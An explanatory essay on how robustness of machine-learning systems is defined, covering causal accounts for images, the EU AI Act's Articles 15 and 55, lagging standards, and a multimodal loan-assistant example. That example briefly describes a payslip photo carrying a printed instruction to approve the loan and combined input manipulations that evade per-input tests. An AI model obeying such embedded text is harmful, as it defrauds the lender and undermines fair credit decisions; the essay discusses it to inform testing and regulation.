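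Generalization usually means low error on new data from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't cover changed conditions. Some researchers extend the word to data from other distributions. Even then, it differs from robustness because it concerns only performance, whereas an explanation can also be robust or fragile. Freiesleben and Grote object that the wider notion doesn't specify which distributions count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. This is a weak reason to separate the two concepts, since anyone could add a domain and a tolerance to "generalization", as Freiesleben and Grote did to "robustness".

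Extrapolation means predicting outside the range of the training data while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Robustness also has to cover cases where that relation changes. For example, a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID in 2020 but were less typical of the 2022 variants.

The concept closest to robustness is uncertainty quantification, but it weights each scenario by its probability, whereas robustness counts every scenario in the domain regardless of its probability. Suppose 99% of a hospital group's scans come from machines on which a model is 90% accurate, and 1% come from a machine on which it is 60% accurate. The expected accuracy is 89.7%, but with a tolerance of five points the model isn't robust across machines, because its accuracy is 30 points lower on that one machine.

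Under this distinction, the corruption robustness of Hendrycks and Dietterich belongs with uncertainty rather than robustness, because it weights fog and blur by how often they occur. The general definition can again cover it, but only if someone redescribes the modifier as the whole mix of weather rather than the fog in one picture.

### A causal account for pictures

A narrower definition can say more. Drenkow and colleagues found that formal definitions were largely absent from the 53 vision studies they reviewed, so they proposed a framework based on how a picture comes about:

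1. The task separates what the model should recognise, such as a road sign, from its surroundings.
2. The surroundings include weather, light and other objects that may hide the sign.
3. A sensor records the scene and may add noise or blur.
4. Software processes the recording, for example by compressing it.
5. The finished picture and the task together determine the label.

A robust model also does well under conditions of the surroundings, the sensor or the processing that are possible but rare. Weather e is rare if its probability p(e) is below a small threshold δ. To test the model in rare weather, an evaluator replaces the usual distribution of weather with one in which rare weather is common, and checks the model on every kind of sign under that distribution.

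Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows snow, and a classifier is right 40% of the time in snow and 95% of the time otherwise. Its accuracy on an ordinary test would be 94.9%, which hides the problem. If half the test pictures showed snow, its accuracy would be 67.5%.

This account specifies the domain and justifies including such pictures because the world sometimes produces them. It also separates rare conditions, such as snow in the town where the developers collected their pictures, from a true change of distribution, such as a move to a country with different signs. Drenkow and colleagues leave out attacks because an attacker fits the change to the model, whereas changes caused by the weather don't depend on the model.

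However, the line between the two kinds of change depends on which distribution the developers assume. If they had assumed one that covers the whole world, the foreign signs would be rare samples and reading them would be a matter of robustness. Drenkow and colleagues accept that nobody knows the true distribution in most situations, and they found that studies seldom examined how likely their corruptions were. The account is also hard to extend because its steps describe cameras. A similar model of how people mistype a sentence is easy to imagine, but a person trying to jailbreak a chat model is not a rare environmental condition like unusual weather.

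### What Article 15 requires

Legislators face the problem in practice, because one wording has to bind the maker of a medical device and the maker of credit-scoring software. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, analysed the wording that the European Union adopted in 2024. Article 15 of the Act covers high-risk systems and requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle. It then treats robustness and cybersecurity separately:

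| | Robustness, Article 15(4) | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the failure | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment | Attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit vulnerabilities |
| Required level | "As resilient as possible" | Resilient, with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
| Measures | Technical and organisational, such as backup plans | Technical, against threats such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples |
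| Closest idea in machine learning | Robustness to natural shifts | Robustness to attacks |

Most published machine learning research on robustness therefore falls under cybersecurity in this law. A high score on RobustBench is some evidence of cybersecurity in the law's sense, but very little evidence of what the law calls robustness.

The law's vocabulary isn't consistent. Recital 27, part of the AI Act's non-binding introduction, counts resistance to deliberate manipulation as "technical robustness". The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers accidents as well as attacks, yet a certificate issued under it can count as proof of cybersecurity under Article 15 of the AI Act.

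Of the four parts of the definition, Article 15 specifies broad modifiers but leaves the domain and the tolerance almost undefined. Nolte and colleagues infer from the wording that the robustness duty is slightly stricter than the cybersecurity duty, perhaps because a provider has more control over faults than over attackers. They also note that providers choose their own accuracy metric and that a model may look more robust under one metric than another. In an extreme example, the TabularBench network got a perfect score by predicting that every borrower would default.

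General-purpose models, such as large language models, come under different rules. Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models against attacks and document the results. Nolte and colleagues found no matching robustness requirement, so Article 55 covers jailbreaks but not typing errors or noisy data. The Act gives no reason for this omission, which Nolte and colleagues suggest may result from the political negotiations, since the first draft didn't deal with general-purpose models. The difference between "adequate" and "appropriate" may mean nothing, because the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions use a single word for both.

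### Dates and missing standards

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

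Those standards are meant to specify what Article 15 leaves open. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

Standards work on cybersecurity is further along than on robustness. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard, went out for comment in May. Robustness was originally going to share a standard with accuracy. Work on a separate robustness part began only on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

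The two efforts also start from different kinds of definition. The European bodies have adopted an international report on neural networks, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases the report's definition of robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No useful model can do that, so every product would fail the definition if it were taken literally. The cybersecurity draft instead uses a list of threats. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft's scope repeats the threats in Article 15(5), including poisoned data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. An auditor can test a product against each threat on the list, but the list can't include attacks that nobody has thought of.

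### The case for standards that depend on context

Tamponi and colleagues argue that no standard written for all systems can be specific enough. They would first ask what has to stay stable and what it has to withstand, and then base the tests on the use, the data and the kind of model.

Tamponi and colleagues use two studies of medical images as their main example. Both studies used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease and measured how well it separated sick patients from healthy ones. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer detector with six attacks at three strengths each. In the other, they trained a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American X-rays. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in context lead to very different tests.

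The tuberculosis and kidney cancer studies may have used different tests because their researchers were interested in different threats. The kidney cancer study also trained and tested on images from different sources, and attackers could target a tuberculosis model too, so both hospitals might need both tests. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, that data type alone doesn't determine how robustness is defined, since two sets of medical images led to such different evaluations.

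They propose general standards that would fix the principles and vocabulary, and standards for each field that would list the changes that matter there. A public repository would collect tests and let providers suggest new ones. This would make duties comparable across fields and testable within each one. Nolte and colleagues' warning about metrics is relevant here, because providers who suggest tests can favour the ones their products pass. Someone other than the providers would need to decide which tests are compulsory.

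Standards bodies are already drafting separate accuracy standards for different types of data. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists separate drafts for computer vision and for language. Doing the same for robustness would give each field a set of permitted changes that it can test, such as small pixel changes, synonyms or affordable edits to a record. This approach works less well for systems that take several kinds of input.

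### A loan assistant that reads a photo, a letter and a form

A bank might use an assistant to recommend whether to grant a loan, based on a photo of the applicant's payslip, a short letter from the applicant and a completed form. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use, so Article 15 would apply.

| What happens | Does a definition for one data type cover it? |
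|---|---|
| The photo is blurred | Yes, tests of image corruption do |
| The letter contains typing errors | Yes, tests of text do |
| The applicant overstates their income on the form | Yes, tests of tables do |
| The applicant forges the payslip to match the false income | No, the two changes work only together |
| The photo contains a printed instruction to approve the loan | No, it is too large for a pixel budget and isn't in the letter |

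A system can pass a separate test for every kind of change and still fail when changes are combined. Suppose the assistant adds up points from the three inputs and recommends approval at 10. An applicant who should be refused has 7. The permitted changes can add at most 2 points through the photo, 1.5 through the letter and 2 through the form. An evaluator who varies one input at a time never sees a score above 9 and could issue three valid certificates, one for each input. But an applicant who changes any two inputs can reach at least 10.5 and be recommended for approval.

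This affects how auditors apply the law. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring each component to be assessed and the results combined into an overall judgement, though they acknowledge that technical solutions can depend on one another. In the loan example, no way of combining the three certificates reveals the failure, so the auditor has to test the inputs together.

A broader definition works better here. The permitted set can include everything an applicant could submit at a cost below the expected gain, as in Kireev and colleagues' work on fraud. The cost of a forged payslip, a flattering letter or a false income is then measured in euros, so the budget no longer depends on the type of data. Pixel and synonym tests are still useful for finding failures within that set.

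Price can't be used to measure accidental changes, because nobody pays for a photo to be blurred by accident. The evaluator needs to know how often such changes happen, which is closer to the approach of Drenkow and colleagues. The assistant therefore still needs two definitions, but one is for deliberate changes and the other for accidental ones, rather than one each for images, text and tables. Article 15 makes nearly the same distinction. It is less clear whether its term "unauthorised third party" covers an applicant who lies on the form, since that person is a customer whom the bank asked to fill it in.

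The division also affects who is responsible. A company that builds the assistant on another firm's general-purpose model has to meet both duties in Article 15, while the model's developer has at most the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. The company would therefore be responsible for misread payslips, even though the other firm trained the model that reads them.
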